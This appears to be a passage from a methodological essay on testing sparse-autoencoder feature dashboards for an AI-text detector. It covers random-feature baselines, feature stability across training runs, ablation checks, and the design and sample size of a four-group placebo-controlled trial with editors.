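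Other tests do separate trained features from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which researchers controlled a specific computation by editing a few features, while frozen random directions did much worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match terms between biomedical vocabularies. The researchers stated in advance which results would make them withdraw their claim. Trained features beat random ones by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first.

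*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial predictions, used a simpler test that a designer could easily copy. It scored each feature on passages written to fit a different feature's name. Accuracy should be low on this test, and it was 2–4% for SAE features but 36–66% for single neurons and random directions, which are active on almost any text. If swapping the labels on a dashboard's cards hardly lowers their scores, the original scores are little evidence that the labels fit.

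Random baselines can also change what a successful result means. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAE features to detect that a model had undergone fine-tuning, a further round of training. The signal was 15.9 standard deviations away from ordinary variation between runs with the trained features, and 16.4 with random directions in their place, so the detector worked but its success was not evidence about the trained features.

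Small differences between scores may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that label accuracy scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 before anyone should treat the difference as real. Two other popular benchmarks had a more basic flaw, because some of their scores fell as the SAE received more training. A designer should check that a score improves as the SAE is trained before using it to compare dashboards.

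### Training the SAE again

A display that depends on the model can also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared between two training runs if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, runs on a small model shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for the larger Llama model. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in only one run.

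A feature's label can score well even when another run produces no close match for the feature. One feature, described as responding to articles and other words common in legal language, scored 0.91, but its closest counterpart in another run was a poorly labelled feature for punctuation and short words.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this study compared only decoder weights and used smaller SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features often responded to word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than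 removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features also covered roughly the same region of activation space in every run. The runs evidently divided that region differently, as two census offices might draw different districts around the same households.

But the features at the top of a dashboard may be the least stable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked each of GPT-2's features by how much switching it off damaged the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of features, so a few dozen exceptional ones could have had little effect on their averages.

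Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, which put 70–99.9% of the variation in a model's middle layers along a single direction. The direction is the same every time, but each SAE rebuilds it from a different set of features. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features common to two runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In Google's Gemma 2 models, where one direction is less dominant, the shares were 87% and 92% without the correction.

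A designer should therefore test the features that appear on the cards, not just the average feature. Four repeat runs catch most unstable features, since one that appears in only half of all runs has a one-in-16 chance of appearing in all four. Each run needs new starting weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that one type of SAE looked unusually stable in published comparisons partly because its runs all started from the same decoder.

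### Changing a feature and watching the output

The next check starts with the SAE as a whole. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed (*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*). Later layers passed more easily than early ones in Llama-3-8B, but the layer mattered much less in GPT-2. A pass doesn't show that any individual feature does what its card implies.

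For that, the designer has to suppress a feature and compare the change in the output with the dashboard's prediction. She also has to suppress other features as a control, because almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow. In their swaps between states, Birardi and Paulo used random features as one control and, as a more demanding one, features with matching influence in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels. The matched features redirected the answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 73% for the labelled groups, so influence alone does not explain the labelled groups' effect.

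The check must also be able to fail. If the detector's score is the sum of its features' contributions, deleting a feature from the sum always lowers the score by the amount on the card. The designer learns more by suppressing the feature inside the language model, or by rewriting the submission without formal connectives and running the detector again.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a good example of such a check by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from text in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person then examined the 67 features the classifier used and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random features left it at 24.4%. In a larger model, accuracy rose from 18.2% to only 50.0%.

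Four complications can make such checks misleading:

- **The place of measurement.** Researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the token where it is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that SAEs differing only in one training choice picked the same token just 13.9% of the time. Most of their apparent disagreement about a feature's effect disappeared when he measured them all at the same token. The detector's designer should measure the effect on the passage that the editor will see.
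- **Cancellation.** Some of Delisle and Tan's unstable features partly cancelled one another out. Switching off one of them disturbed the balance, so it looked more important than it was.
- **Silent features.** In a test on invented data that the survey cites, a good SAE had 22 features that closely matched true ones. Two of them stayed inactive whenever the true feature was present, so suppressing them did nothing.
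- **Similar labels.** In another experiment in the survey, a language model had to predict which of three to five similar features would steer an output. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from example passages alone and 0.355 when it also saw each feature's promoted tokens and later connections.

### A trial with four groups

A dashboard that passes these checks is ready to test with people, but one more calculation can show that a trial is unnecessary. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a way to estimate the most an ideal reader could gain from an explanation. In the two human studies it reanalyses, the information on screen could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. The detector's designer could train a simple statistical model to predict from the cards whether a label is wrong. If the model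 does no better than guessing, editors probably won't do better either.

The trial needs submissions of known authorship and a detector with known mistakes. The researchers can plant a fault, for example by training a copy of the detector to score second-language phrasing as "AI". Each editor then judges 40 submissions, ten of which the detector has mislabelled. The researchers assign editors at random to four groups.

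| Group | What editors see | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The submission | Shows how many of the detector's mistakes people would make anyway |
| Answer only | The submission and label | Shows the effect of the label |
| Answer and display | The submission, label and real cards | Shows whether the dashboard helps |
| Answer and placebo | The submission, label and uninformative cards | Shows whether any convincing cards would have the same effect |

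*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to include the placebo. Language models standing in for readers became more confident when given written explanations of an energy forecast, but no more accurate on any of five tasks. The researchers attribute the added confidence to the presence of text, whatever its content. The same comparison still needs to be tested on people.

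A good placebo card would show features that are active in the submission but barely affected the label, with contribution bars copied from another submission. Random highlights would make a poor placebo because editors would notice that they make no sense. A few raters should confirm beforehand that the placebo cards look as plausible as real ones.

The placebo cards also have to be substantially wrong, because slightly altered cards might work almost as well as real ones. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions about line graphs from highlighted regions. The highlights overlapped with the region the AI really used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People's ratings of the explanations tracked how accurately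 they predicted the AI's decisions only when the highlights were fully correct, so ratings are least useful when something is wrong with the display.

All groups should see the same submissions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used this design so that differences in difficulty could not explain differences between groups. For each submission, the researchers record the editor's decision, the time it took and her confidence from 1 to 5. They use the decisions to calculate agreement with correct labels and the error recovery rate. For the group without AI, they use accuracy on the same ten mislabelled submissions.

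The detector is wrong in a quarter of the trial's cases but only a tenth of real ones, and editors who often see mistakes may become more careful than usual. Matching the real error rate would require 100 submissions per editor, which the researchers could spread over several days.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that editors who see only the label correct 30% of its mistakes, and that the magazine would adopt the dashboard if it raised this to 45%. The researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of judgements needed in each group is

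n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% and 80%. The formula assumes independent judgements, but an editor who doubts one label is likely to doubt others. If each person judges m faulty cases and the correlation between her judgements is ρ, the researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

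That gives 304 judgements per group, which requires 31 people per group and 124 in total. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a small pilot should check, because a higher value would require many more people.

| Faulty cases per person | People per group if correlation is 0.1 | People per group if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 | 31 | 60 |
| 20 | 24 | 54 |

By this standard, many published experiments are too small. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison of explanations for visual puzzles, for example, each group made only 80 judgements of wrong answers.

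The calculation covers a single comparison, which the researchers should name in advance, most obviously the real display against the answer alone. If they want equally strict tests of three comparisons, they need about 41 people per group. They should also draw the faulty submissions from a larger pool and give each set of ten to the same number of people in every group. Otherwise the result might apply only to ten particular texts.

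A trial of this size could still miss a serious drop in accuracy. Suppose the dashboard raises recovery from 30% to 45% but lowers agreement with correct labels from 95% to 90%. If 90% of labels are correct, overall accuracy would fall by three percentage points. If each person reviews 30 correctly labeled cases and the correlation is the same, detecting that fall in agreement would take about 56 people per group. An organization that can't recruit that many people should report the range of falls in agreement that its results can't rule out.

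### Signs of failure

| Result | Likely meaning | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | The cards reassure people without informing them | Hide the cards until the editor asks for them, and show how much of the label they explain |
| The placebo raises recovery as much as the real cards | Any cards make people look more carefully | Replace the cards with a prompt to check, which is cheaper |
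| Neither set of cards raises recovery | People misread the cards, or the cards contain no useful evidence | Test comprehension, then either train editors or choose other features |
| Recovery rises and agreement falls | People have become more suspicious of every label | Show evidence for and against the label, and display cards only in doubtful cases |
| Agreement rises, recovery falls and decisions get faster | The cards have replaced checking | Ask for the editor's own view before showing the label |
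| People with AI do worse on faulty cases than people without it | The label itself is misleading them | Hide the label at first; better cards may not be enough |

With 31 people per group, the margin of error on a difference in recovery is about ten percentage points either way, so a trial that shows no improvement can't rule out a modest one.

### Planted faults and real ones

The most serious objection to this trial is that planted faults may be easier to see than real ones. In the experiment on professions, gender predicted the answer perfectly during training, whereas a real detector's bias against second-language writers would probably be weaker and spread over several features. Researchers who know the dashboard may also choose faults it shows well. Even so, in the planted-fault competition, people had trouble diagnosing such faults reliably.

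Only some of the faults in the editor's task need to be planted. A detector that mislabels one submission in ten makes plenty of real mistakes, and the researchers can collect them from texts whose authors are known. They won't know why each mistake happened, but they need only the correct answer to score her decision. Five of her ten faulty cases could be real mistakes and five planted, with separate results for each group. The sample size above would be too small to compare the two groups precisely, but a large gap between them would still be a warning.

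An auditor's task requires planted faults, because she has to find a cause and someone has to know the cause to check her answer. A team that did not build the dashboard should plant the faults, including some that are rare and some that are spread across many features. Some models should have no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

Poor results on strong, simple faults are good evidence against a dashboard. They are not conclusive, because an artificially trained fault may leave unusual traces that the display misses. Good results justify only a limited launch, after which the magazine can add each confirmed mistake to the test set and repeat the trial when it replaces the detector.
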